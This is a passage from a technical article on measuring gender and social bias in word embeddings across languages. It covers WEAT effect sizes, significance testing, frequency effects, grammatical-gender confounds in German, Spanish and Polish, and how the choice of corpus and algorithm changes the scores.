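When the gap between the two lists is 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the spread within a list (r), d is 0.89, 1.41, 1.79 and 1.94. As r grows, d approaches 2 but never passes it, so differences between strong associations almost disappear. In the Wikipedia embeddings of Lauscher and Glavaš, the career and family scores of 1.59 in German and 1.87 in Russian look similar, but they correspond to r values of about 2.6 and 5.3. By this measure, the Russian lists are twice as far apart.

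The ceiling is easiest to reach with very short lists. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that with one word in each list, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in similarity. In their embedding, *door* was more male than *curtain* with *masculine* and *feminine* as the attribute words, and more female with *woman* and *man*; d was 2 in both cases. A comparison of *dog* and *cat* also reached 2, with a raw difference of only 0.001.

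Longer lists avoid this extreme case, but d can still move in the wrong direction. Schröder and colleagues tested stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model. When they used fewer titles, the male and female jobs were more clearly separated, yet d was lower. They conclude that the WEAT is useful for confirming that a bias exists, but not for measuring its size.

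A score near zero is also hard to interpret. *The SAME score* (2022) describes an embedding in which *secretary* and *engineer* have the same relative similarity to *he* and *she*. Both words might lean towards *he*, but the WEAT would show no bias, because it only compares the two lists with each other. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), an early draft of the paper by Schröder and colleagues, already warned that a low d does not guarantee low bias.

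Neither score is enough alone, so a study should report both, along with the four average similarities and the spread within each list. Readers can then see whether two languages differ in the size of the association, the scale of the embedding or the consistency of the lists. The choice of similarity measure matters much less. Lauscher and Glavaš got nearly identical effects in English when they replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance.

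### Why significance is not an amount of bias

A p-value depends on the number of words as well as the strength of the association. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.8 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06 with eight words in each target list and about 0.002 with 25. Similarly, in the XWEAT results, the Croatian score of 1.10 for instruments and weapons is significant, while the Turkish score of 1.09 for physical and mental illness is not. The original English lists have 25 words each for instruments and weapons, but only six for each type of illness.

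Very short lists can produce a p-value of zero. With one word in each list, only two divisions are possible, the real one and its reverse. If the real gap is positive, neither division gives a bigger one, so a program that counts only bigger gaps returns p = 0. This is why *door* and *curtain* differed "significantly" in both directions. Counting the real division as well would give a p-value of at least 0.5.

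The usual test is also one-sided. As Mukherjee and colleagues explain, a negative d with a p-value above 0.95 is a significant association in the reverse direction. A reader who looks only for p-values below 0.05 would wrongly conclude there was no association.

Some studies average only the significant results. Lauscher and Glavaš do this for the three tests that were significant in all seven languages: flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and career and family. Croatian has the lowest average over all six tests, 0.81, but comes fourth on these three, with 1.46. The difference between the highest and lowest averages shrinks from 0.75 to 0.38. Choosing tests this way removes the low and negative scores, which are much of the evidence that languages differ. Two of the three tests it keeps don't concern social groups.

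### How certain a single score is

The mathematics, arts and science lists in the original tests have eight words each, so each word contributes an eighth of its list's average. If the sixteen words in two such lists are divided at random, d has a standard deviation of 2/√15, or about 0.52, whatever the words' individual scores are. A random division would therefore often give a score as large as the German mathematics score of 0.46.

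This uncertainty matters even more when we compare two languages. The mathematics score is 1.30 in English and 0.46 in German, a difference of 0.84. If we treat the eight words in each list as independent samples, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 2. This includes zero, so the two scores alone don't establish that the languages differ.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that the usual calculation hides further variation because each target word's score is already an average over the attribute words, and the test treats these averages as raw data. They instead model every individual similarity, estimating an average for each word and for the whole group together, and include neutral words for comparison. Their intervals were wide, and with the usual short word lists they found few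 strong reasons to claim a systematic bias. Their objection matters most when a researcher wants to draw conclusions about male and female words in general, not just those on the list.

Training also adds uncertainty. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained embeddings 32 times for each combination of three English corpora and two algorithms, changing only the random starting values. Gender scores were acceptably stable for most words, but more often unreliable for rare ones. The corpus also mattered. The gender scores of the eight mathematics words were consistent with one another in a Reddit forum about science, but often not in one about history. If the same words can measure one idea in one English corpus and several in another, their translations may do so too.

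A corpus may also contain too little evidence about a word. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024) developed GloVe-V, which estimates how precisely the counts in a corpus determine each word's position. In American texts from 1900 to 1999, the career and family test had a higher d than the science and arts test, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Its uncertainty estimates hold the corpus fixed, so they don't show how much the results would vary if different documents had been collected. The method also works only for GloVe, and only for words with enough different neighbours. In a corpus of New York Times articles, it covered 36 percent of words in an embedding with 300 numbers per word and 96 percent in one with 50.

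To put an interval on the difference between two languages, a researcher can combine several of these sources of variation:

1. Draw documents at random from each corpus, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Train an embedding on it with new random starting values, and repeat this perhaps twenty or more times per language.
2. For each pair of embeddings, draw words with replacement from every target and attribute list. When the lists are translations, draw the same items in both languages, so that *algebra* and its translation enter or leave together.
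3. Calculate the score in each language and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times across the embeddings. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the interval.

Resampling the documents shows whether a few unusual articles drive the result, and resampling the words shows whether a few list entries do. For lists of eight words, the interval will probably still be too narrow, because resampling cannot add words missing from the list. It also repeats some words, which makes a list look more uniform and tends to raise d, so the researcher should calculate an interval for the raw gap as well.

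### Word frequency and proposed replacements

More resampling cannot correct a systematic error in a bias score. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a word equally likely to appear near *man* and near *woman* gets a score of zero only if *man* and *woman* are equally common. This is because cosine similarity divides by the length of each word's vector, which depends on the word's frequency.

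In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) demonstrated a frequency effect by randomly shuffling all the words in the English Wikipedia, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys any real association. Embeddings trained on the shuffled text still placed common words closer to the male words, and GloVe placed rare words closer to the female ones. A likely reason is that male words are more common, since *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million.

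The WEAT subtracts one target list from another, so this error largely cancels out if the two lists have similar frequencies. Translation can make those frequencies differ. The ratio of male to female words may also vary between languages, for example because Spanish speakers often leave out subject pronouns. The shuffling experiment covered only English, but a researcher could repeat it in each language to see what score the lists get from text without any associations.

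Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing the WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA). Like the test that Matthews and colleagues used, RIPA measures how far a word lies along a single direction between female and male words. It doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector, which avoids one problem but leaves its range dependent on the embedding, so scores in two languages aren't on the same scale. RIPA also requires paired words, as *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes, and a language with one pronoun for "he" and "she" lacks the most obvious pair.

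Another replacement does without embeddings. Valentini, Rosati and Blasi (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, use the logarithm of a ratio:

score = log (probability of the word near female words / probability of the word near male words)

Suppose *nurse* makes up 20 of every million words near female words and 5 of every million near male words. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. "Four times as likely" means the same in Turkish as in English, and the counts also give a confidence interval. On the shuffled Wikipedia, this score showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight male lean throughout. However, it counts only words that occur near each other, so it misses associations that an embedding picks up from similar contexts. It is also noisy for rare words, a particular problem in small corpora and in languages where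 each word has many forms.

Changing the score can change the result. Du and colleagues compared the WEAT's cosine difference, RIPA, and a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. Across words, the three scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, but for most individual words they agreed poorly when the researchers varied the gendered word pair. A difference between languages is more convincing if it appears with both an embedding score and a count-based score.

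### Tests that should succeed everywhere

Besides the flower and insect test, researchers can check an embedding with more general positive and negative words. The 45-language comparison did this for every embedding before measuring prejudice. It used translations of 25 positive words, such as *beauty* and *victory*, and 25 negative ones, such as *earthquake* and *arson*, leaving out insects and weapons to avoid ambiguous words. The positive words had to be significantly closer to a separate list of pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and the negative words had to show the reverse. This is stricter than a WEAT, which can give a positive score even if both lists are closer to the pleasant words, or both are closer to the unpleasant ones.

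The researchers dropped the languages that failed the check from the corresponding analyses: Cebuano, Japanese, Latin, Vietnamese and Welsh in the Wikipedia data, and Cebuano, Hebrew, Latin and Vietnamese in Common Crawl. Japanese and Welsh passed in Common Crawl, and Hebrew passed in Wikipedia, so the language alone can't explain a failure. The Chinese Wikipedia embedding passed despite its similarities of 0.88. The check therefore tests whether an embedding separates positive from negative words, but not whether its raw gaps are comparable with those of other languages.

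*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) offers some independent support for using positive and negative words this way. It found that the direction from negative to positive was very similar in English and Polish embeddings. The comparisons with French were harder to interpret because botanical terms and proper names got mixed in. The size of the scores still varies between languages, as España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño's flower and insect scores showed, so researchers should expect only the direction to be the same everywhere.

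The XWEAT results give little support for correcting a language's gender scores by dividing them by its flower and insect score. This correction assumes that a language scores low on both because its embedding weakens every association. Across the seven languages, the flower score correlates at −0.02 with the career score, 0.69 with the mathematics score and 0.17 with the science score. With so few languages, none of these correlations is significant. Dividing the career scores by the flower scores would move English from a tie for third place to last, mainly because English has the highest flower score.

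The correction would also carry any fault in the flower and insect lists, such as a mistranslated flower or an insect that people eat, into the gender score. It would be justified only if a weak embedding reduced both scores by the same proportion. Researchers could test this by training English embeddings on smaller and smaller samples of one corpus and comparing how fast the two scores fall. Until someone shows that they fall proportionally, a weak flower score is a reason to inspect the embedding and the lists, and perhaps to leave the language out, but not to adjust its gender score.

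## Keeping grammatical gender out of the measurement

Even a well-chosen score can mislead if grammar moves words towards *man* or *woman* regardless of their meaning. This can happen in Spanish, German or Polish because articles and adjectives change to match a noun's gender (agreement).

### How agreement draws nouns together

*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) gives an example from Italian. *Viaggio* ("journey") is masculine and occurs with masculine forms such as *lungo* ("long"), while *gita* ("trip") is feminine and occurs with *lunga*. In English, *journey* is one of the ten nearest neighbours of *trip*, but in Italian *viaggio* is not among the ten nearest neighbours of *gita*, most of which are feminine. *Donna* ("woman") takes the same articles and adjective endings as *gita*, so we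 would expect *gita* to lie closer to *donna* than *viaggio* does.

Grammatical gender can affect a word's score as much as the stereotypes that researchers want to measure. Gonen and colleagues scored words by how far they lean towards *he* rather than *she*. In English, *manager* scored 0.06 and *nurse* −0.10. With the Italian pronouns *lui* and *lei*, *secolo* ("century", masculine) scored 0.073 and *zuppa* ("soup", feminine) −0.079.

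They then divided 529 pairs of nouns for things into those that share a gender in Italian or German and those that don't. The English translations of the same pairs served as a control.

| Average similarity of pairs | Same gender | Different genders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English translations of the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
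| English translations of the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

English nouns have no gender, so the differences in the English rows must come from what the words mean. Meaning explains little of the Italian difference but more than half of the German one. This could be chance, or German gender may be less arbitrary than it looks. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) quotes the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who in 1933 saw "no practical criterion" for predicting a German noun's gender. But *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) argues that a noun's meaning may influence both its gender and the adjectives that writers use with it. If so, a correction that removes everything connected with grammatical gender will also remove some meaning.

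### The same films in four languages

In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi compared the effect of grammatical gender on word embeddings with that of an ordinary stereotype. They used film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, with 5,700 parallel documents per language. The corpora ranged from about 2.6 million words in Dutch to 2.9 million in English. Because the documents are translations of one another, differences in subject matter can't explain differences in the scores.

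They also made a lemmatized copy of each corpus. Lemmatization replaces every word with its dictionary form, so Spanish *pequeño* and *pequeña* ("small") both become *pequeño*. They trained ten word2vec embeddings on each version and averaged the results. The table shows the results of the career and family test on the original text. The test statistic is the raw gap calculated with sums instead of averages.

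| | English | Dutch | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test statistic | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.53 | 0.13 |
| d | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.0 (printed "01.0") |
| p-value | below 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | above 0.3 |

The effect is significant in English and Dutch but not in German or Spanish. Dutch nouns have two genders, but these don't correspond to masculine and feminine, so the study counts Dutch as a natural-gender language. The Spanish d of 1.0 is probably a misprint for 0.10, since a true 1.0 should have given a p-value near the Dutch one.

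The German results are also odd because the test statistic is two and a half times the English one, yet d is only about half as large. Dividing the statistic by d gives a rough measure of how much the words' scores vary, which is nearly five times as high for German as for English. Grammatical gender would have this effect, because it separates the scores of masculine and feminine nouns within the same list. The German d may therefore be low because the scores within each list vary widely, not because the association is weak.

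McCurdy and Serbetçi next replaced the career and family words with nouns for objects that have opposite genders in German and Spanish, such as "sun" and "moon". The association of masculine nouns with men and feminine nouns with women reached a d of 1.9 in both languages, close to the maximum of 2. Grammatical gender produced a stronger "gender bias" than the career stereotype did in any of the four languages.

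They also compiled lists of five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic, so that they could compare career words with family words of the same gender. Among masculine nouns the test statistic was −0.03 in German and 0.01 in Spanish. Among feminine nouns it was 0.80 in German (d = 1.1, p = 0.04) and 0.19 in Spanish. A researcher who used only masculine nouns would therefore have found no career bias in German. If grammar simply moved all feminine nouns towards women by the same amount, the shift would cancel in these comparisons, and masculine and feminine nouns would show the same career bias. Either grammar and topic interact in a more complicated way, or five nouns per list are too few to give a reliable result.

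In the lemmatized corpora, the association between grammatical gender and men or women fell below 0.2 in every language. The career and family bias also fell in German and English. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so removing it cannot explain the English drop. In English and Dutch, the lemmatization had deleted part of what the test is supposed to measure by merging the gendered pronouns into *he*, so that "she runs the office" and "he runs the office" became the same sentence.

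### Subtracting the grammatical direction

Researchers who start from a trained embedding can't lemmatize its corpus, but they can look for grammatical gender in the word vectors. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and found the direction that best separates their vectors. They could predict the gender of other nouns from this direction alone, with 92 percent accuracy in Spanish and 83 percent in French.

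They found a second direction from pairs such as *hombre* ("man") and *mujer* ("woman"). Its cosine with the grammatical direction was 0.389, so the two overlap without being the same. They then subtracted the grammatical part from the man–woman direction:

new direction = man–woman direction − (its overlap with the grammatical direction) × grammatical direction

Most Spanish nouns for things, such as *map* and *spoon*, lie near zero on the new direction. This method corrects the direction used for measurement without changing the word vectors.

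Nouns for people need different treatment, since *enfermera* ("female nurse") ought to lie on the female side. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether the masculine and feminine forms of an occupation are equally far from neutral. If *doctor* scored 0.10 towards men and *doctora* 0.25 towards women, the bias would be the difference, 0.15. In Spanish, the feminine forms were generally further from neutral. That may reflect a belief that women in these jobs are exceptional. But Spanish also uses the masculine form for mixed groups and for doctors in general, which would bring *doctor* closer to neutral even without such a belief.

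Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, went further and removed grammatical gender from the word embeddings. They wanted to explain why an earlier test in Polish had linked women with science and men with the humanities, the opposite of what psychologists find in Polish speakers. The Polish words for the sciences were feminine, which suggested that the grammar had reversed the score.

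They worked with fastText embeddings of five gendered languages. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on 6,000 nouns for things to tell masculine from feminine. This gives a grammatical direction.
2. Subtract from every word its component along that direction. If the direction is (1, 0), for example, a word at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0, 0.8).
3. Train a new classifier on the changed words and repeat until it can only guess.

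The first classifier was more than 96 percent accurate in every language. After one subtraction, accuracy still averaged 75 percent, so a single direction doesn't capture all the grammatical information. Accuracy fell to 50 percent after about fifteen rounds of subtraction.

The table gives d before and after the correction for grammatical gender. The second column comes from counting feminine nouns in the published lists, which have 18 entries each for science and the humanities. The last column gives the results of a test on inanimate nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as the Italian words for *molecule* (feminine) and *atom* (masculine).

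| Language | Feminine nouns, science / humanities | Science male, humanities female | Career male, family female | Masculine things male, feminine things female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16 / 16 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.91 | 1.55 → 0.30 |
| French | 17 / 14 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14 | 1.82 → 0.40 |
| Italian | 17 / 14 | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 1.79 → 0.58 |
| Spanish | 18 / 13 | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52 | 1.83 → 1.23 |
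| Polish | 18 / 12 | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91 | 1.85 → 1.34 |

Before the correction, the science scores closely follow the imbalance in feminine nouns between the word lists. German has the same number of feminine nouns on both sides and the highest score. Spanish has five more on the science side and Polish has six more, and both have negative scores. Five languages is a small sample, but this is the pattern that grammatical gender would produce.

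The correction raised all ten gender scores, by 0.24 on average, but left the languages nearly as far apart as before. The range of the science scores fell from 0.82 to 0.76, and the languages stayed in almost the same order. Only the German science score was significant after the correction. In Spanish and Polish, nouns for things still showed a strong grammatical effect, so the remaining differences may be partly grammatical. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan point out that their method assumes two genders, but German and Polish also have a neuter, and Polish divides its plurals differently.

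They judged the correction partly by whether scores moved towards the association found in people. This check is weak, because a method that inflated every score would also pass it. Their other checks are better. After the correction, the embeddings solved analogies as well as before or slightly better, and more than 90 percent of 2,000 nouns in each language moved towards neutral. The Spanish word *fuerza* ("strength", feminine) went from a d of 1.0 on the female side to almost zero.

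In Polish, the flower and insect score also rose, from 1.00 to 1.34, and the instrument and weapon score rose from 0.71 to 1.19. Neither test involves men or women. The scores probably rose because grammatical agreement draws together any two nouns of the same gender, including a flower and a pleasant word. Grammatical gender can therefore affect any test built from nouns.

### Less biased German texts or more feminine German nouns?

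The same reasoning applies to German's low scores in XWEAT, which Lauscher and Glavaš took as a sign of less biased texts. Their paper doesn't include the German word lists, but most of the English words have an obvious translation. The next table gives the genders of the usual translations in three languages (f for feminine, m for masculine, n for neuter), with the XWEAT scores.

| | German | Spanish | Italian |
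|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics words | 8 f | 6 f, 2 m | 6 f, 2 m |
| Arts words in the same test | 5 f, 2 m, 1 n | 6 f, 2 m | 6 f, 2 m |
| Mathematics score (d) | 0.46 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Science words (without *Einstein*) | 6 f, 1 n | 6 f, 1 m | 6 f, 1 m |
| Arts words in the same test (without *Shakespeare*) | 4 f, 2 m, 1 n | 5 f, 2 m | 5 f, 2 m |
| Science score (d) | 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.10 |

All eight German mathematics words are feminine: *Mathematik*, *Algebra*, *Geometrie*, *Infinitesimalrechnung* (calculus), *Gleichungen* (equations), *Berechnung* (computation), *Zahlen* (numbers) and *Addition*. Among the arts words, *Tanz* (dance) and *Roman* (novel) are masculine and *Drama* is neuter. Grammatical gender therefore links mathematics to women more strongly than it links the arts to women, which lowers the score.

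A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan found a d of 1.55 for German nouns for things before correction. By the formula in the previous section, the distance between masculine and feminine nouns is then about 2.45 times the typical spread within a list. If neuter nouns lie halfway between them, each feminine noun is about 1.23 spreads on the female side and each masculine noun 1.23 on the male side. Averaged over the lists, grammar moves the mathematics words by −1.23 and the arts words by −0.46, which reduces the gap between the two lists by 0.77.

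Adding back the 0.77 and allowing for the extra spread that mixed genders create in the arts list raises the German mathematics score from 0.46 to about 1.1, compared with 1.30 for English. The same calculation raises the science score from 0.05 to about 0.6, roughly halfway to the English 1.30. If the translators chose *Kalkül*, which is masculine as a mathematical term, the corrected mathematics score would still be about 1.0.

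The estimate takes the strength of the grammatical pull from another embedding and applies it equally to every noun, so it shows only that grammar could be responsible for much of the difference. The Spanish and Italian mathematics scores are consistent with the estimate. Their lists have equal numbers of feminine nouns on both sides, and both languages score much higher than German. The science scores don't fit it, because Spanish scores 1.16 and Italian 0.10 even though their lists have the same mix of genders. Something other than grammar must explain that gap.

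To test whether grammatical gender lowered the German mathematics score, researchers could replace *Tanz*, *Roman* and *Drama* with the feminine nouns *Malerei* (painting), *Musik* and *Oper*, make the same replacements in English, and rerun the test. The score should rise to about 1 if grammar lowered it, and stay near 0.46 if German Wikipedia contains less of the stereotype. Until this is done, the low score is poor evidence of how much of the stereotype the texts contain.

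### What each remedy may wrongly remove

| Remedy | Where it helps | What it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Include both forms of a word | Nouns for people, such as *Freund* and *Freundin* | How often writers choose each form |
| Match genders across the lists | Nouns for things | Typical words that have the wrong gender |
| Lemmatize the whole corpus | All nouns | Pronouns and endings that identify women |
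| Neutralize only the neighbouring words | All nouns, while keeping their separate forms | The same pronouns and endings |
| Subtract a grammatical direction | Finished embeddings | Meaning that overlaps with grammatical gender |

Including both masculine and feminine forms can't correct the German mathematics score, because *Mathematik* has no masculine form. Giving the two forms equal weight can also hide a social fact, because it discards the difference in how often they are used. Matthews and colleagues found that *Wissenschaftler* is far more common than *Wissenschaftlerin* in the German Wikipedia.

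Matching the nouns' grammatical genders is the easiest remedy to check, since anyone can count the nouns of each gender. It doesn't guarantee that the grammatical effects cancel, because their strength can vary from word to word, for example with frequency, as Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan warn. Matching can also be impractical. German has few masculine names for academic subjects, so a list of masculine sciences would be short and unusual.

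Lemmatization removes real evidence along with grammar because agreement also marks the sex of people. The Polish sentence *Pracowała w biurze* means "She worked in an office". It has no pronoun, so only the verb ending *-a* shows that the worker was a woman. Changing the verb to its dictionary form removes the link between women and offices. Ordinary lemmatization would keep the pronoun *she* in the English sentence, so it can delete more evidence in one language than in another.

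Gonen and colleagues left each target word unchanged and altered only the neighbouring words, either lemmatizing them or changing them all to one gender. For Italian, changing the neighbours to feminine forms removed 92 percent of the excess similarity, relative to English, between nouns of the same gender. For German, lemmatizing the neighbours removed all of it.

A first attempt removed only 35 percent of the effect of grammatical gender in Italian and 12 percent in German. One reason was that Italian *delle* ("of the", feminine plural) has two masculine equivalents, the common *dei* and the rarer *degli*. Changing every *delle* to *degli* still left a sign of gender, because *degli* then appeared mostly with nouns that had been feminine. In German, *eine* is nearly always feminine, but the dictionary program also allowed a rare masculine reading, so it left the word unchanged.

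Their corrected Italian word list also treats *lui* ("he") and *lei* ("she") as forms of one word, which did no harm in a study of nouns for things. Someone measuring social bias should keep those pronouns separate, and ideally also the masculine and feminine forms of any adjective or verb that agrees with a word for a person. For adjectives and verbs, the program would have to work out what each one agrees with, which is harder than looking up its gender.

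Projection needs no corpus, but a single subtraction can leave most of the effect of grammatical gender in place. Gonen and colleagues applied a standard English method to Italian nouns. Although it set each noun's lean towards *he* or *she* to zero, it reduced the extra similarity between nouns of the same gender by only 17 percent. Repeated subtraction removes more, but it may also remove part of the difference between *man* and *woman*, since those words also differ in grammatical gender.

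When comparing languages, it is sensible to match genders across the lists first and then apply projection as a second test. If the two methods give different answers about which language has the larger bias, the ranking isn't reliable. Running the bias test on nouns for things before and after any correction also helps. In Spanish and Polish, this check revealed a large grammatical effect that the classifier had not detected.

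### Grammatical gender in language models

Current language models represent a word with a different vector in each sentence, so the grammatical gender signal may vary with context. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for this signal in BERT-type models. They took nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in Spanish and nearly 6,000 in French, placed them in ten neutral template sentences, and also collected Wikipedia sentences containing the same nouns.

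The simplest way of finding the direction worked best: average the numbers of all masculine nouns and subtract the average for all feminine nouns. With the template sentences, removing this direction eliminated 96 to 99 percent of the gender gap between nouns for things, depending on the model and language. But it kept only 76 to 92 percent of the gap between paired occupations such as *actor* and *actriz* ("actress"). The rest was lost, although those words really do refer to men and women. (One of the paper's formulas measures the gap along the direction just removed, which would always give zero. The reported percentages must come from its other definition, which uses a direction for gender in meaning.)

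The loss also differed between languages. In the multilingual model XLM-R, the correction kept 83 percent of the occupation gap in Spanish and 76 percent in French. If a researcher applied the correction in both languages and then found less occupational bias in French, part of the difference could come from the correction.

Xiao and Li recommend template sentences over natural ones. Templates removed more of the noun gap in all six combinations of model and language, but when the score also accounted for the occupations, natural sentences did better in three of the six. Spanish and French have similar two-gender systems, so the results may not carry over to German or Polish.

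*Beyond Content* (2025) found that in German, Russian, Italian, French and Spanish, the grammatical gender of a word in the prompt influenced whether image generators showed men or women. The effect held even for occupations, although in some examples feminine grammar reduced the number of women shown.

### Many forms, compounds and pieces of words

Languages mark words for more than gender. English *mother* has the plural *mothers* and a possessive, while Polish *matka* has ten forms, depending on its number and its role in the sentence. An embedding usually treats each form as a separate word, so the evidence about mothers is divided among ten words. A translated list normally contains only the dictionary form, which mostly appears as the subject of a sentence. A test using that list would therefore miss many sentences in which someone helps, thanks or visits a mother.

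Turkish nouns take endings for possession and place, so *evimizde* is a single word meaning "in our house". Lemmatizing nouns is safer in Turkish than in Polish because Turkish has no grammatical gender that lemmatizing could remove. In any language, researchers can instead include all the common forms and weight them by frequency.

FastText's use of spelling helps with rare forms, and Lauscher and Glavaš suggested that it might make fastText less sensitive to social bias. But in a gendered language, spelling may strengthen the grammatical signal, because endings often reveal gender. German nouns ending in *-ung*, such as *Berechnung* and *Gleichung*, are feminine, and fastText gives them a shared component even if they never have the same neighbours. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan needed fewer rounds of subtraction with word2vec, which doesn't use spelling, than with fastText. They caution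 that the word2vec embeddings also came from different corpora and had fewer numbers per word.

How a program splits text into words can create or remove an association. In English, *business woman* puts *business* next to *woman*. German writes *Geschäftsfrau* as one word, so a program that splits text at spaces doesn't count *Geschäft* and *Frau* as neighbours. Chinese is written without spaces, so a program must decide whether 女医生 ("female doctor") is one word or two. It counts *female* as a neighbour of *doctor* only if it splits them; otherwise the sentence adds nothing to the counts for *doctor*. Running the test with two segmentation programs would show whether a Chinese score depends on this choice.

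Language models also split rare words into pieces. Xiao and Li followed the common practice of averaging the pieces to get one set of numbers per word. But if a model keeps *profesor* whole and splits *profesora* ("female teacher") into *profesor* and *a*, the average for the feminine form includes a piece that is identical to the masculine form. The two forms may then look more alike than the model's use of them would justify. Researchers can check for this by counting the pieces in every list and repeating the test with words that the model doesn't split.

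## Separating the effect of the language from the effect of the corpus

Even with good word lists, a suitable score and no interference from grammar, a researcher who compares German with English is still comparing only some German texts with some English ones. The effect of choosing different texts is easiest to see within a single language, where no translation is needed.

### The same test on different English texts

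Lauscher and Glavaš compared seven languages and also ran the English tests on Wikipedia, Common Crawl web pages, and tweets, using GloVe for all three corpora. An asterisk marks a score that is not significant at the 5 percent level.

| Association tested (d) | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
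| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant (three tests) | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.2* |
| Science male, arts female | 1.3 | 1.3 | not significant |
| Physical illness long-term, mental illness short-term | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.7* |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's unpleasant | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8* |

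Wikipedia and Common Crawl give almost the same results, but Twitter shows less bias on every test. The mathematics score is 1.4 lower for Twitter than for Wikipedia, a larger difference than the 0.84 between English and German on that test with fastText and Wikipedia. If the English data had come from Twitter, English might well have scored as less biased than German.

Lauscher and Glavaš were surprised by the low Twitter scores and did not explain them. The Twitter embedding may be weaker in general, since the instrument and weapon score also fell, from 1.5 to 1.0. But that score fell by only a third, while the mathematics association disappeared.

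They also kept the corpus fixed and changed the algorithm. CBOW is a version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, and Dict2vec adds dictionary definitions to the training text. Dict2vec has no entries for most of the names, so it has no score in the three rows for tests with names.

| Association tested on English Wikipedia (d) | CBOW | GloVe | fastText | Dict2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
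| Flowers and insects | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.66 |
| European American and African American names (three tests) | −0.36* to −0.28* | 1.16 to 1.40 | −0.18* to −0.09* | – |
| Career and family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 | – |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| Science and arts | 0.39* | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Physical and mental illness | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
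| Young and old people's names | 0.09* | 1.17 | −0.61* | – |

(The paper marks the GloVe science score as not significant, probably by mistake. Its text describes GloVe as biased on every test, and the fastText score of 1.30 is significant.)

The algorithm hardly affects the career score but almost entirely determines the race scores. FastText's use of spelling can't be the whole explanation, because CBOW ignores spelling and its race scores are even lower. Comparisons between languages should therefore use the same algorithm for every language, and even then the result may hold only for that algorithm.

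### Seven kinds of English

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, compared a wider range of English texts, with seven corpora ranging from toddlers' conversations to old novels and totaling about 65 million words. They reduced words to their dictionary forms and trained a fastText embedding on each corpus. The table shows two of their four tests. A positive score means the embedding links women with home or the arts, and men with work or science.

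| Corpus | Words (millions) | Home and work, d | Arts and science, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children speaking to parents | 2.6 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Parents speaking to children | 5.8 | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| Children's books | 4.6 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Children's films and television | 6.7 | 0.97 | −0.44 |
| Adults' telephone conversations | 3.1 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Adults' books | 40.3 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| Adults' films and television | 2.1 | 0.69 | −0.11 |

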